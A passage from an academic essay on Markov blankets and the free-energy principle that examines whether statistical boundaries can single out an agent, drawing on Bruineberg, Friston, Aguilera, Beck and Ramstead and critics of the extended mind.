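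Bruineberg and colleagues make the same point with a network of eighteen hidden variables and two observed ones. If they label the node x10 as internal, its blanket has six members: two parents, two children and the children's two other parents. If they label x9 as internal instead, the blanket is different and includes x10, because the two nodes share a child. A modeller therefore can't use the blanket to work out what is internal, since finding the blanket requires choosing that first. They also notice that Friston's labels fit this network badly, because under both choices the two observed variables count as external and none of the "sensory" states has been observed.

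Researchers have ways of choosing among a system's blankets. In his 2013 simulation of a primordial soup, Friston took the eight most densely connected particles as the internal states. This is a sensible rule, but neither it nor the number eight follows from the definition of a blanket.

Bruineberg and colleagues mention a biological example in passing, the blanket of a whole cell and the blanket of half the same cell. The whole cell's internal states are its contents, and its blanket is the membrane with whatever else mediates between inside and outside. The left half's internal states would be the contents of that half. If molecules affect only their near neighbours, its blanket would consist of the left part of the membrane and a thin slice of fluid across the middle. The contents of the right half would be external states, like the water around the cell. In the chain, X3, X4 and X5 could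 be the contents of a cell whose membrane is X2 and X6. X3 alone is part of that cell, but its blanket is X2 and X4, and X5 is part of X3's environment.

The blanket around a whole cell and the blanket around its left half satisfy conditional independence equally well. Nearly everyone would still say that the whole cell is a better candidate for an agent. There are plausible reasons for this, but they go beyond conditional independence. For instance, the membrane is a physical structure that the cell maintains, while the slice of fluid between the two halves is not a distinct structure.

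The distinction between finding a blanket and choosing its inside also helps explain an apparent contradiction in a 2019 paper by Ramstead and others, which Bruineberg and colleagues quote. Ramstead and others claim that blankets are "a result of the system's dynamics", so that living systems draw their own boundaries, but they later describe "placing our Markov blanket around Homo sapiens". Bruineberg and colleagues object that something one can place at will is not a result of the dynamics. Both descriptions can be partly right, because the dynamics determine which variables screen off the human species from the rest of the world, but the researchers decided to ask about that species.

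### How the choice of variables creates and destroys blankets

We have so far taken the seven variables as given. A scientist who measures the same chain differently may get a different set of blankets, even for the same internal states.

X2 and X6 have a correlation of 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. Someone who knows X3, X4 and X5 finds no correlation left, so the three together screen off X2 from X6. Now suppose that an instrument records only the average of the three. That average has a correlation of 0.714 with X2 and the same with X6. The partial correlation is then

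(0.410 − 0.714²) / (1 − 0.714²) ≈ −0.20

Conditioning on the average makes the correlation between X2 and X6 negative. For a given average, a high X2 suggests a high X3, so X5 is probably lower, which in turn suggests a low X6. Also conditioning on X1 and X7 shrinks the partial correlation only to about −0.11, so X6 belongs to the Markov boundary of X2 in this coarser set of variables, although it is four steps away.

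Whether a blanket survives depends on which summary the modeller keeps, not just on how much detail it retains. Keeping X4 alone would replace three numbers with one, just as averaging does, but it would screen off X2 from X6 perfectly, because 0.410 − 0.64 × 0.64 is zero up to rounding. The average does worse, even though it draws on all three variables.

Coarse-graining can also create a blanket. Suppose the internal states are X3 and X5. Their blanket must include X4 as well as X2 and X6, because X4 lies between them and directly affects the expected values of both. If the modeller keeps only the difference X3 − X5, the effect of X4 cancels, because a high X4 raises the expected values of X3 and X5 by the same amount. X2 and X6 then screen off the difference from X1, X4 and X7, so X4 becomes an external state even though the chain has not changed.

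Averaging the internal or external states cannot destroy a blanket, because if a set of variables is independent of the outside given the blanket, then so is anything computed from that set. But the blanket may be lost if its own states are averaged. This matters for Friston's account of nesting, in which the reduction operator summarises the blanket states.

The choice of variables often depends on the instrument. Functional brain imaging records changes in blood oxygen over small volumes of tissue called voxels, each containing a great many neurons. Bruineberg and colleagues note that nobody can use such data to model the firing of single neurons, and that modellers usually prefer the simplest network that accounts for their data. A voxel-based network will therefore have one node where a finer recording might justify thousands. If a voxel's signal is roughly an average, the result for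 X2 and X6 gives some reason to expect dependencies between regions that a finer recording would explain away.

Spector and Graham (2022), in a commentary on the same paper, complain that the free-energy principle doesn't identify the particular variables that an explanation of the brain needs, whether large-scale or small-scale. This seems right, but it doesn't make blankets arbitrary. The triple and its average both accurately describe one chain, and whether either of them screens off X2 from X6 is a matter of fact. The mathematics doesn't determine which description to use when asking where an agent ends.

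### The doctor's hammer and ever closer causes

Bruineberg and colleagues' best-known example is the knee-jerk reflex. When a doctor taps the tendon below a patient's knee with a hammer, neurons in the spinal cord fire and the leg kicks. The patient can also kick on purpose, through a motor command from the brain. The network therefore has two arrows into the spinal neurons, one from the hammer and one from the motor command. Another arrow runs from the spinal neurons to the leg's movement, which someone else could also cause by kicking the leg.

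If the motor command is the internal state, its Markov blanket includes its parent, the patient's intention, and its child, the spinal neurons. The blanket also includes the doctor's hammer, even though it is outside the patient's body, because the hammer is the other parent of the spinal neurons. Once we know that the neurons have fired, learning that the doctor used the hammer makes a command from the brain less likely, just as finding a flat battery makes an empty tank less likely when a car won't start.

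The hammer stays in the blanket if we choose the spinal neurons as the internal state instead, because it is one of their parents. The other person's kick is also in the blanket because it, like the neurons, causes the leg to move. Few people would count either the hammer or the kick as part of the patient, or even as part of the patient's senses. Calling the hammer a sensory state would also be strange because it would suggest that the spinal neurons are inferring the doctor's intentions.

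The motor command's boundary depends on which variables the modeller includes. The network leaves out the steps between the hammer and the spinal neurons: the hammer stretches the tendon, and the stretch sends a signal along a nerve. If the modeller adds a node for the stretched tendon, the tendon replaces the hammer in the boundary. This is a good reply to the objection that Markov blankets make the hammer part of the patient, but the modeller can add more nodes. A node for the nerve signal would make the tendon external, and a node for the chemicals released at the end of the nerve would make the signal external.

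The chain allows the same move. We can add a variable halfway between X3 and X4 that has a correlation of √0.8, or about 0.894, with each. The original correlations don't change, since 0.894 × 0.894 ≈ 0.8, but the boundary of X4 is now the new variable and X5, and X3 is external. A second variable, halfway between the first one and X4, has a correlation of about 0.946 with X4 and moves the boundary closer. A third has a correlation of about 0.972, and mathematically we can keep adding variables forever.

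Bruineberg and colleagues take the general worry from the cognitive scientist Michael Anderson, who argued that one cannot locate the edge of the mind at the cause closest to the brain. There is always a closer cause than the light at the retina or the pressure at the fingertip, until the search reaches the chemicals at the nearest synapse or the ions at the last gate in a cell membrane. In practice, modellers stop much earlier by choosing a finest variable, such as a whole neuron or sense organ. That choice is reasonable, but it determines where the blanket lies.

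## Finding blankets in real systems: approximate, moving and disputed cases

In every example so far, somebody chose the variables and the internal states before looking for a blanket. A defender of blankets could attribute this to the toy networks and argue that real physical systems might have natural boundaries, which a good enough procedure might find in raw data. That would require real systems to have blankets, which is disputed, and those blankets would have to follow things that move.

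### Friston's primordial soup

The 2013 simulation in which Friston took eight particles as the internal states was an early attempt to derive the boundary from the physics. It contained 128 particles, as did the soup he later divided with his grouping operator. Each particle had a position, a velocity and some chemistry, which followed the Lorenz equations, a standard example of chaos. Particles influenced one another only within a distance of one. They repelled each other strongly at close range and attracted each other weakly if their chemistry was in step, and a pull towards the centre kept the soup together. Friston switched off the chemical influence that a random third of the particles had on others.

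He ran the soup for 2,048 simulated seconds and recorded which pairs had come within range at least once in the last 256. The result is a table A with an entry for each influence of one particle on another. From it he computed

B = A + Aᵀ + AᵀA

where the three terms pick out a particle's children, its parents and its children's parents. He then gave every particle a score, which is high if B links the particle to others with high scores. (Mathematically, the scores are the principal eigenvector of B.) The eight highest scorers became the internal states, and B supplied their blanket.

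The scores rank the particles, but they contain no cut-off. Suppose that nine particles stand in a row and each influences its immediate neighbours in both directions. The middle one scores highest, and the scores fall off smoothly towards the ends: 1, 0.95, 0.81, 0.59 and 0.31. B links each particle to those up to two steps away, since a neighbour's other neighbour is another parent of the same child. The boundary then depends on how many internal particles the modeller asks for:

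| Number requested | Internal | Blanket | External |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3, 4, 6, 7 | 1, 2, 8, 9 |
| 3 | 4, 5, 6 | 2, 3, 7, 8 | 1, 9 |
| 5 | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 1, 2, 8, 9 | none |

Friston chose the 256-second window, as he did the number eight. Over a longer window, more pairs would have come within range at some point, so the blanket around any given set of particles would have either stayed the same or grown.

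Friston did find that the chemistry of the internal particles predicted the movements of some external ones. As a control, he reversed the external record in time, and five of the 82 external particles gave a stronger result in the true record than any of them gave in the reversed one. He then blocked the chemical influence of the internal, the sensory or the active particles. Each time the cluster broke up within 512 seconds, whereas the intact cluster kept its shape. These results are fair evidence that the cluster was a real structure, but weaker evidence for its exact boundary, because the paper reports the tests only for eight internal particles. A cluster with six or twelve might have broken up just as readily. Friston calls his the "principal" blanket and concedes that a system can have many others.

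### Why a missing influence does not guarantee a blanket

Friston identified his blanket from a table of influences and did not report checking whether the inside of the cluster was independent of the outside, given the blanket. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, pointed out that the literature had treated two definitions as one. Under the first, inside and outside have no direct influence on each other, while under the second they are conditionally independent in the long-run distribution of states. The paper proved with counterexamples that neither definition implies the other.

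An invented example shows why the first does not imply the second. A wall with a heater inside it stands between two rooms, and the heater determines the wall's temperature whatever happens in the rooms. Write b for the temperature of the wall and μ and η for those of the rooms, all measured from their averages:

db/dt = −b + noise

dμ/dt = −μ + c × b + noise

dη/dt = −η + c × b + noise

The number c is how strongly the wall warms the rooms. Neither room affects the other, so the wall is a blanket by the first definition. But if the wall was hot an hour ago, both rooms may still be warm after it has cooled. Someone who knows only the wall's present temperature can therefore still learn something about one room from the other. With independent noise of the same strength in each equation, the partial correlation of the two rooms given the wall is

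c² / (4 + c²)

which is 0.2 when c is 1. If the rooms also warmed the wall exactly as strongly as it warms them, and c were small enough for the temperatures to settle down, the partial correlation would be zero and the wall would be a blanket by both definitions.

Biehl and colleagues also objected to an assumption, added in some later versions of the free-energy principle, that removes certain circular flows between the four kinds of state. Combined with the missing influences, this assumption also prevents the sensory states from directly influencing the internal ones. The four kinds then form a chain from external to sensory to active to internal, and it is hard to see why the second should still be called "sensory". They also proved that the central lemma of the 2013 paper is wrong as stated. They noted that this does not affect models in which a scientist assumes a free-energy-minimising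 agent from the start, and does not show that the general idea is worthless.

In *Some Interesting Observations on the Free Energy Principle*, Friston, Da Costa and Parr replied that some of the observations were correct but none "confound" the principle. The disagreement then moved from whether the implication holds in general to how often it fails.

### How often exact blankets occur

Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, worked out the answer for the simplest case, linear systems with weak influences and equally strong noise everywhere. If only the largest effects are counted, the missing influences do produce a blanket. The next level of precision adds a new term, which is the sum of each blanket state's influence on the inside multiplied by its influence on the outside (c × c in the example of the wall). The blanket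 is exact only if these products are zero or cancel out, which is true of relatively few systems. One kind that meets this condition, to this level of precision, is a one-way loop in which sensors affect only the inside and actions affect only the outside.

The free-energy principle also requires that no circular flow link the four kinds of state. In these linear systems, the influences between the states must then be symmetrical, so the light would have to respond to the eye as strongly as the eye responds to the light. Aguilera and colleagues regard this symmetry as highly unusual for living things. They expected nonlinear systems to have the same problem, but their proof does not cover those systems.

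A second paper, *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (Aguilera, Poc-López and colleagues, 2022), tested two nonlinear systems. Aguilera and colleagues measured *conditional mutual information*, which is how much the inside reveals about the outside to someone who already knows the blanket. It is zero for an exact blanket and positive otherwise. The first system was a pair of Lorenz systems that influence each other through one variable each. Friston and others had earlier found a blanket in this pair by approximating its distribution with a bell curve, but they had not claimed that the true distribution had a blanket. Aguilera and colleagues simulated ten million trajectories, sorted them into a six-dimensional histogram, and found that inside and outside remained dependent given the blanket. The histogram has about 244 million cells, far more than there were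 trajectories, so some of the apparent dependence could be sampling error. But the same analysis gave a value close to zero for a pair with no influence on each other.

The second system was a network of six magnets that flip at random under one another's influence, small enough for the researchers to calculate its distribution exactly. When the influences were equal in both directions, the network had an exact blanket. The researchers then drew 10,000 sets of unequal influences and compared the networks by their distance from equilibrium, meaning how easily one could tell a recording of the network from the same recording played backwards. Networks further from equilibrium tended to be further from having a blanket. This is awkward for a theory of life, since organisms stay alive by keeping far from equilibrium. But both systems have only six variables, and Aguilera and colleagues acknowledge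 that larger ones might behave differently.

### Large systems and whole histories

The best-developed reply centres on system size. Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, derived exact conditions for systems whose long-run distribution is Gaussian. In the standard form of the partition, internal and external states are independent given the blanket if a certain sum of products is zero. Each product has one factor for the circular flow between an external and a sensory state, and another for the statistical link between that sensory state and an internal one. If most variables interact with only a few neighbours, most of these factors are zero.

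The argument next relies on lists that are mostly zeros. If two lists of n numbers each have three nonzero entries in random places, the chance that no position is nonzero in both lists is 29 per cent when n is 10, 91 per cent when n is 100 and 99 per cent when n is 1,000. In a large system, the products should therefore nearly always be zero.

The weak point seems to be the assumption of "random places". The fluid just inside a patch of cell membrane and the fluid just outside it both interact with that patch, so their nonzero entries coincide however large the cell is. The products would be zero for most pairs of internal and external variables, but may well be nonzero for pairs that face each other across the membrane. Heins and Da Costa leave this open. They write that whether blankets are "rare" depends on which systems one expects to meet, and they ask for tests in realistic models.

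Ramstead and colleagues are more confident. *On Bayesian Mechanics* reports a proof by Dalton Sakthivadivel that the probability of finding a blanket (he calls it a "weak Markov blanket") tends to one as systems of a very general class get larger. They conclude that blankets are hard to construct in small systems but ubiquitous in large ones, which include most physical systems. The proof assumes that parts of the system have few direct influences on one another. Because it describes a limit, it does not give the size at which a particular cell would have a good enough blanket. The probability also applies to systems drawn at random from a class of equations, and an organism is not drawn that way.

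Another reply uses whole histories instead of the state at the present moment. Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, accepted that the critics' derivations were largely correct and that the usual formulation is inappropriate for certain simple systems, but conjectured that a formulation in terms of histories would rescue the principle. This works for the two rooms, because the wall's past temperatures account for all the warmth the rooms have in common and leave only each room's own noise. Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, also work with histories, and explicitly assume that the noise on the two sides is independent. They acknowledge that such systems do not generally have blankets in their long-run distributions, as the critics had maintained.

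The version with histories is probably right that blankets exist, but it makes them very common. Any set of variables has one, provided that something remains outside the set, so the left half of a cell qualifies as readily as the whole cell. The claim that blankets appear in almost every large system has the same problem. Establishing either claim would answer critics who doubt that organisms have blankets, but it would make it harder to use blankets to distinguish an organism from half of one.

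### Choosing a tolerance

A defender can also accept that blankets at a single moment are approximate. Most scientific concepts apply only approximately, and Aguilera and colleagues themselves allow that a blanket can be a reasonable approximation when influences are very weak. But then someone has to decide how much dependence to tolerate. For the heated wall, the dependence between the rooms rises quickly with the strength of the heating:

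| Strength c | Partial correlation given the wall | Conditional mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0025 | 0.000003 |
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

Suppose these three rows described the surface of a cell, the surface of an organ and the edge of a team. With a tolerance of 0.01 for the partial correlation, only the cell would have a blanket. With 0.1, the organ would also have one, and with 0.3, so would the team. Two researchers who disagree about whether groups are agents could agree on every measurement and differ only about the tolerance.

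A loose tolerance can also make blankets unnecessary. In the chain of seven variables, the two ends have a correlation of about 0.26, so at a tolerance of 0.3 they would count as independent even without conditioning on any of the variables between them.

The choice between measuring total leakage and leakage per patch of surface also matters. Conditional mutual information adds up over independent pairs of variables, so a surface with a thousand separate patches would leak a thousand times as much as a single patch, although no part of it would be leakier. A limit on total leakage would therefore favour small boundaries, unlike a limit per patch. Neither limit is obviously right for comparing a cell with an animal.

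The choice of tolerance would matter little if, say, the surfaces of cells leaked a thousand times less than every arbitrary line through their contents, because any tolerance within that gap would pick out the same boundaries. The width of the gap in real cells is an empirical question, and the critics and defenders discussed here answered each other with equations and small simulations, which can't settle it. Even a wide gap would only separate boundaries that count from those that don't, and ranking the ones that count by how tight they are would be a further step.

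### Agents that move

The walls and membranes discussed so far do not move. Sam Eisenstat, a researcher on the theory of agents, has argued that a Markov blanket cannot follow an agent that moves in response to its surroundings. His colleague Abram Demski made the argument public.

A beetle stands on square 3 of a strip of five squares. A light flashes on the left or the right at random, and the beetle walks one square towards it, to square 2 or square 4. A physical model of the strip has one variable for the contents of each square at each moment, and a blanket is a fixed set of such variables. After the move, a boundary around square 2 contains the beetle half the time and bare ground the other half, while a boundary around both squares always contains the beetle and some bare ground. No fixed set therefore encloses the whole beetle and nothing else in both cases.

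If the beetle always walked left, the boundary could move left with it. The difficulty arises when the beetle responds to the outside world, as nearly everything we might call an agent does.

Demski calls it a mathematical error to place the boundary around square 2 if the light flashes on the left and around square 4 if it flashes on the right. Independence is a property of the whole probability distribution, before anyone knows which way the light flashed. Once somebody knows the value of every variable, nothing is left to learn, so any set would count as a blanket.

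One could instead build a model with a single variable for the state of the beetle at each moment, wherever it is. This restores the blanket, but whoever builds such a model has already identified the beetle. Demski originally concluded that attempts to define agents by their blankets were doomed for this reason.

John Wentworth, who also works on the theory of agents, replied that Demski's notion of a blanket was too narrow. A blanket must consist of random variables, but they do not have to be nodes in the original graph. "The temperature of the beetle's shell, wherever the beetle is" is a valid random variable. Its value is a complicated function of the contents of all five squares, and it still describes the shell when the beetle moves. A set of such variables could screen off the inside of the beetle from everything else.

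Wentworth thought something was still missing, suggesting that if we don't know where the agent will be, we presumably don't know which functions of the physical variables form its blanket. Demski disagreed even with this concession, because someone can know the shell's temperature without knowing where the shell is. Demski revised his post to say that its argument had unnecessarily assumed that the blanket must relate neatly to a causal model.

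Giving up that assumption makes it harder to identify an agent's inputs and outputs. Demski would like the agent's boundary to have both, and arrows in a causal graph would supply them, but it is not clear how to recover the direction of influence for a variable that depends on all five squares. One suggestion is to build a second, coarser causal model on top of the physical one, so that every intervention on the physical variables corresponds to an intervention on the coarse ones. "Shell temperature" could then have causes and effects of its own.

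Wentworth seems right that a blanket can move with an object, and Demski was right to revise the claim. But a modeller can't define "the temperature of the beetle's shell" without a rule for recognising a beetle. Other rules give variables that move with the beetle just as well, such as the temperature of its left half or of the air one millimetre above it. Allowing blankets to move therefore adds many candidates without ruling any out.

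### An algorithm that detects moving blankets

Beck and Ramstead agree that moving blankets greatly increase the number of candidates, so they add a principle for choosing among them. They write that the presence of a blanket indicates a possible way to divide a system "and nothing else". To choose, they use Occam's razor, preferring the division that gives the simplest description of how the whole system behaves. They acknowledge that this takes them outside the logic of the free-energy principle.

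They also want to include things that exchange matter with their surroundings, such as the candle flame that Friston had ruled out. They think he was looking for a blanket made of the same molecules from one moment to the next. A flame travelling down a fuse has an edge where the fuel is igniting, and that edge moves while the fuel stays in place.

The algorithm takes a recording of many small elements over time, such as the position and velocity of each ball in a toy or the temperature at each point of a fuse. It assumes that a few hidden variables drive all these measurements. For one object, these variables form three groups, one each for the environment, the blanket and the inside. The environment and the inside can influence each other only through the blanket.

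At each moment, every element is labelled environment, blanket or internal. The label determines which group of hidden variables accounts for the element's measurements. Labels can change, but an element cannot switch from environment to internal without first being part of the blanket. A molecule of food, for example, would have to pass through the membrane to become internal.

The algorithm has to infer both the labels and the hidden variables. It starts from a guess, then alternates between finding the most plausible labels given the current hidden variables and re-estimating the hidden variables given those labels. After each round, it adjusts the equations that connect everything. Beck and Ramstead ran it at least ten times on each system and kept the run with the highest score. The score is a negative variational free energy, which penalises needless complexity. This free energy belongs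 to the scientist's model of the data, so a good label reduces the scientist's surprise, not the system's.

They tried the algorithm on four simulated systems.

Newton's cradle is the desk toy in which five hanging balls pass a swing from one end to the other. An older method that looks for a fixed blanket always found one object, centred on the middle ball, however the balls moved. The new algorithm found two partitions. In the more common one, the moving balls are the object, the resting balls are the environment, and the blanket consists of the balls that are just colliding, so it is empty most of the time. In the other, the resting balls are the blanket, the ball on one side is the object and the ball on the other side is the environment. Beck and Ramstead note that people also see the toy in both ways. This is a point in the algorithm's favour, but it also makes the toy a clear example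 of one system with two good partitions.

For the burning fuse, the data were the fuel, oxygen supply and temperature at 200 points over 800 moments, for 200 flames. The best run successfully followed the moving boundary, labelling the burning zone as the object and its front and back edges as the blanket. When a flame went out, the object disappeared from the labels. Other runs sometimes labelled the burnt part of the fuse as the object, but they scored worse. Oddly, the hidden variable for the environment tracked the flame's position better than the internal variable did, while the internal variable tracked the heat that the flame released.

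The third system was a single point moving on the Lorenz attractor, which has two lobes. The algorithm labelled the point as "object" near one lobe, "environment" near the other and "blanket" in between. Beck and Ramstead reasonably interpret this as a change of phase, but the "blanket" here is not the edge of a thing in the ordinary sense. Swapping the labels "object" and "environment" would fit equally well.

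The fourth was a soup of particles that forms something like a cell, with a nucleus, a membrane and, later, rotating arms. Beck and Ramstead allowed for up to eleven objects, and the algorithm used five: the initial disorder, a simple membrane, a complex membrane, a loose nucleus and a tight nucleus. They had hoped to find the parts of the cell, so they count this as a good result. However, the algorithm did not identify the whole cell as an object, and it split the membrane into two objects because the membrane's behaviour changed. Eight particles between the nucleus and the membrane kept switching from one object to another.

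Beck and Ramstead describe their method as free of user-imposed boundaries. Nobody draws the line by hand, but the user still chooses what to measure, the maximum number of objects, the number of hidden variables for each, and how many patterns of measurement a single label may cover. For the cell, they allowed each blanket and each interior only one such pattern, to encourage compact objects. More patterns might have let one label cover both a nucleus and a membrane. These settings play the same role as Friston's number eight, although they constrain the answer much less.

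The version Beck and Ramstead tested also assumes that the hidden variables follow linear equations, so it treats any nonlinearity as noise, and that the labels change independently of the hidden variables. Because of these limits, they advise against relying on it for prediction. They claim no metaphysical significance for the objects it labels, only that good labels help people predict and compress what they observe.

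Once the algorithm has drawn a boundary, the blanket's behaviour determines what *type* of object is inside. Two objects are of the same type in the strong sense if the histories of their blankets have the same statistics. Their insides may differ completely, since anything that produces the same history at the boundary has the same effect on the world. For an agent whose blanket consists of sensory and active states, these statistics include its policy, the probability of each action given what it has sensed.

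They also include the probability of each sensation given the agent's actions, which depends on the environment. Beck and Ramstead conclude that an object's type is always relative to an environment. Suppose two identical thermostats follow the same rule, one in Oslo and the other in Cairo. The one in Oslo records more cold readings and switches the heating on more often, so the two are objects of different types, even though each would behave just as the other does if they were swapped. The same record of readings and switchings also gives the surrounding house a type, so, like conditional independence, it provides no reason to call the thermostat, rather than the house, the object.

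## The argument from many blankets to no unique agent, and the replies

A whole cell and its own left half both have Markov blankets, and the tissue around the cell may have one too. Critics of the free-energy principle infer from such cases that blankets cannot tell us which thing is the agent. No single critic sets the argument out in quite this form, but it comes to this:

1. Whatever persists behind a Markov blanket is an agent.
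2. One region of the world contains many such blankets.
3. Nothing in the formalism ranks one of them above the others.
4. Therefore, the formalism gives no unique agent boundary.

The first two premises imply that the region contains many agents, some nested and some merely overlapping. The third rules out using the mathematics to single out one of them as *the* agent. The conclusion is only about the mathematics, so biology or law might still supply a unique boundary.

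Rejecting the first premise, which is very generous about what counts as an agent, is not enough to defend a unique boundary. Suppose that only some blankets mark agents. If nothing in the formalism separates those blankets from the rest, the formalism gives no agent boundaries. If something in it does, and picks out just one blanket, then the formalism ranks blankets and the third premise is false. A defender of a unique boundary therefore has to deny either that there are many blankets or that nothing in the formalism ranks them.

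It is hard to rule out the unwanted blankets without also ruling out the one we want to keep. Virgo, Rosas and Biehl (2022), in *Embracing sensorimotor history*, describe a friend who gives you a phone number on a piece of paper. You memorise the number and put the paper in a box. Your memory and the paper now share information that is not in your current sensations or movements, so these do not screen off your inside from the outside. A strict test at a single moment therefore eliminates your blanket along with many unwanted ones. Virgo, Rosas and Biehl would condition on the whole history of sensations and movements, which restores your blanket but also a great many others.

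The philosopher Jakob Hohwy instead denies the third premise and gives the blanket around the brain a privileged status. Most others in the dispute accept both premises. The pluralists among them include Clark, in *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket* (2017), and Ramstead, Kirchhoff and colleagues, in *Multiscale integration* (2019). The critics among them include Bruineberg and colleagues, who coined the terms "Pearl blanket" and "Friston blanket", and Facchin, in *Extended predictive minds*, a paper on whether minds extend beyond the body.

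| | Is a blanket enough for an agent? | Does one region have many? | What singles one out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirchhoff and colleagues | yes, for a "rudimentary" agent | yes | nothing, though a further test separates autonomous agents from clocks |
| Clark | for living things, in a thin sense | yes | the theorist's interests |
| Ramstead and colleagues | enough for a "system", if the independence is robust | yes | the phenomenon and the researchers' interests |
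| Bruineberg and colleagues | no | yes, depending on the model | the modeller's choices |
| Facchin | not enough for a mind | granted for the sake of argument | some separate criterion |

Everyone in the table could accept the conclusion. The critics take it as evidence that blankets are the wrong tool for finding agents, while the pluralists think living things really have many boundaries.

### Pearl blankets and Friston blankets

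Bruineberg and colleagues use the example of a map to distinguish two things that the literature calls Markov blankets. A *Pearl blanket* is like a contour line, which is on the map but not in the landscape. It belongs to a model, either a scientist's model of an organism or the organism's own model of its surroundings, and it records which variables in that model screen off which others. A *Friston blanket* is supposed to be like a river, a boundary that exists in the world whether or not anyone models it.

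They connect each kind of blanket with a research programme. In "inference with a model", a neuroscientist might record someone's brain activity and eye movements to find out which generative model the brain uses to direct its gaze. This involves two models, the neuroscientist's own and the one the neuroscientist attributes to the brain. Either may contain Pearl blankets, which make calculations easier because one can ignore the variables beyond them. Using these blankets doesn't require believing that they are physical structures in the head.

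In "inference within a model", the researcher treats the physical system itself as the network, and an agent as something that forms inside it. Bruineberg and colleagues' main example is Friston's primordial soup. They distinguish a real soup of molecules, the simulation that represents it, and the table of influences that Friston extracted from the simulation. They find it unclear why the table records only chemical influences, since the particles also push and pull on one another. Friston identified the blanket in the table, labelled the simulated particles accordingly, and then described the system as having a blanket. Bruineberg and colleagues call this last step a "reification fallacy" because it treats a feature of the model as a feature of the system being modelled.

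They find the same shift in Allen and Friston's paper. Allen and Friston first write that the boundary of a system "can be described as a Markov blanket", which commits them to very little. A page later, they write that a system's existence depends on conserving its boundary, "known technically as a Markov blanket". Here the blanket is the boundary itself rather than a description of it, and Allen and Friston give no argument for the change.

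Some writers also confuse cause and effect. In the 2019 paper that calls blankets "a result of the system's dynamics", Ramstead and colleagues write that a blanket "induces" the partition into internal and external states. On Pearl's definition, a set of variables counts as a blanket because the independence holds, so the blanket cannot also cause the independence. A cell membrane can help cause it by physically holding molecules back. Writers who say that blankets induce independence probably have something like a membrane in mind, and the slip would be harmless if every blanket were a membrane. But a blanket can also be a thin slice of fluid across the middle of a cell, or include a doctor's hammer.

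### The critics' dilemma

According to Bruineberg and colleagues, anyone who wants to draw philosophical conclusions from blankets faces a dilemma. Pearl blankets are legitimate statistical tools, but they don't establish where an organism ends. Friston blankets would establish it, but only with metaphysical premises that the mathematics does not supply and that "may in the end be doing all of the interesting work themselves".

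Bruineberg and colleagues consider three ways to connect the mathematics to the world. A *literalist* holds that the world is a network of interacting systems, each of which is a finer network, so blankets are among the world's parts. They call this a "blanket-oriented ontology" and think it could be interesting, but a literalist would be assuming this picture of reality rather than deriving it from the mathematics.

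A *realist* holds that the blankets in a good model represent real boundaries. But a different recording of the same animal may favour a different model with different blankets. The realist therefore needs a reason to start from one model rather than another, and Bruineberg and colleagues doubt that the blanket adds much once the realist has that reason.

Finally, an *instrumentalist* holds only that it is useful to model the world as having blankets. Bruineberg and colleagues don't object to this view, but they find it less interesting, and they don't think it reflects how most scientists understand claims about the boundaries of organisms. They conclude only that someone who is a realist about science and means these claims literally needs a further argument.

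*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published 35 commentaries with the article. In one of them, *Does the metaphysical dog wag its formal tail?*, Wiese (2022) replies that the need for further premises is neither a secret nor a special weakness of the free-energy principle. Many theories of the mind assume a boundary between a system and its environment, and Wiese points out that none of them derives it from metaphysically innocent assumptions either. Functionalism, for example, defines mental states by their relations to inputs, outputs and one another, and so takes for granted what counts as an input. Wiese finds the principle philosophically fruitful mainly for the idea that internal states encode probabilities about external ones, and most of what he and Friston have argued about life and consciousness relies on that idea. He makes an exception for claims about the boundaries of the mind,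 so his reply offers little support for using blankets to identify the agent.

Sánchez-Cañizares (2022) also resists the conclusion that blankets are mere tools, but he thinks their reality depends on how physics distinguishes a system from its environment in general, and that this distinction needs a metaphysical foundation of its own. He comes close to accepting the second half of the dilemma and promising to supply the foundation it requires.

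Williams (2022), in *Markov blankets*, agrees that a realist needs an account of how the formal model maps onto the physical system, perhaps through some resemblance between them. But she thinks the distinction between Pearl blankets and Friston blankets is just one case of the old dispute over whether scientific models describe reality or are only useful. Bruineberg and colleagues encouraged that reading in an earlier version of their article, where they called Pearl blankets "instrumental" and Friston blankets "realist".

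Some commentators wanted harsher criticism. Menary and Gillett (2022) argue that neither kind of blanket could settle where the mind ends, even once we distinguish the two. *The emperor has no blanket!* (2022) similarly argues that Friston blankets would not achieve what their proponents want, even if we accepted them as a theoretical construct.

Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022) reply to the commentaries in *The Emperor Is Naked*, sorting them by three questions: whether Friston blankets are just Pearl blankets, what using them commits one to metaphysically, and what they can explain. They end by criticising the indiscriminate use of both blankets and the free-energy principle. They evidently still saw a need to distinguish Friston blankets from Pearl blankets.

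The dilemma is a good one because the extra premises needed to find a blanket contain much of the answer. A modeller needs a list of variables and a set of internal states, and choosing the internal states already determines most of the agent's boundary. Needing extra premises is not in itself a problem, since all applied mathematics needs them. A surveyor who calculates the area of a triangular field has to assume that its sides are straight, but can check them without already knowing the area.

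### Whether a blanket can settle where a mind ends

Suppose someone multiplies 347 by 86 with pencil and paper. The paper holds the intermediate results, and most people would fail without it. According to the extended mind thesis, the machinery a person thinks with sometimes includes such props. Its opponents hold that the paper only helps a process that occurs entirely inside the person.

Several philosophers have hoped to settle this dispute by finding the blanket around the thinking machinery and checking what is inside it. The thesis is false if only neurons are inside, and true if the paper is too. Facchin argues that this cannot work even if blankets are real boundaries, which he grants to give the proposal its best chance. His objection therefore does not depend on the distinction between Pearl and Friston blankets.

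Suppose first that the relevant blanket is the boundary of the organism. The paper is then outside the blanket, but excluding it from the mind for that reason begs the question against the extended mind thesis, on which the machinery of thought can lie on both sides of that boundary. A separate proof that the mind ends where the organism does would refute the thesis without any appeal to the blanket.

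The defender can answer that blankets are multiple and nested, so one may surround the brain and another the brain, hand and paper. Facchin replies that we would then need a criterion to decide which blanket surrounds the thinking machinery. That criterion settles the dispute, and the blanket only marks the boundary it selects.

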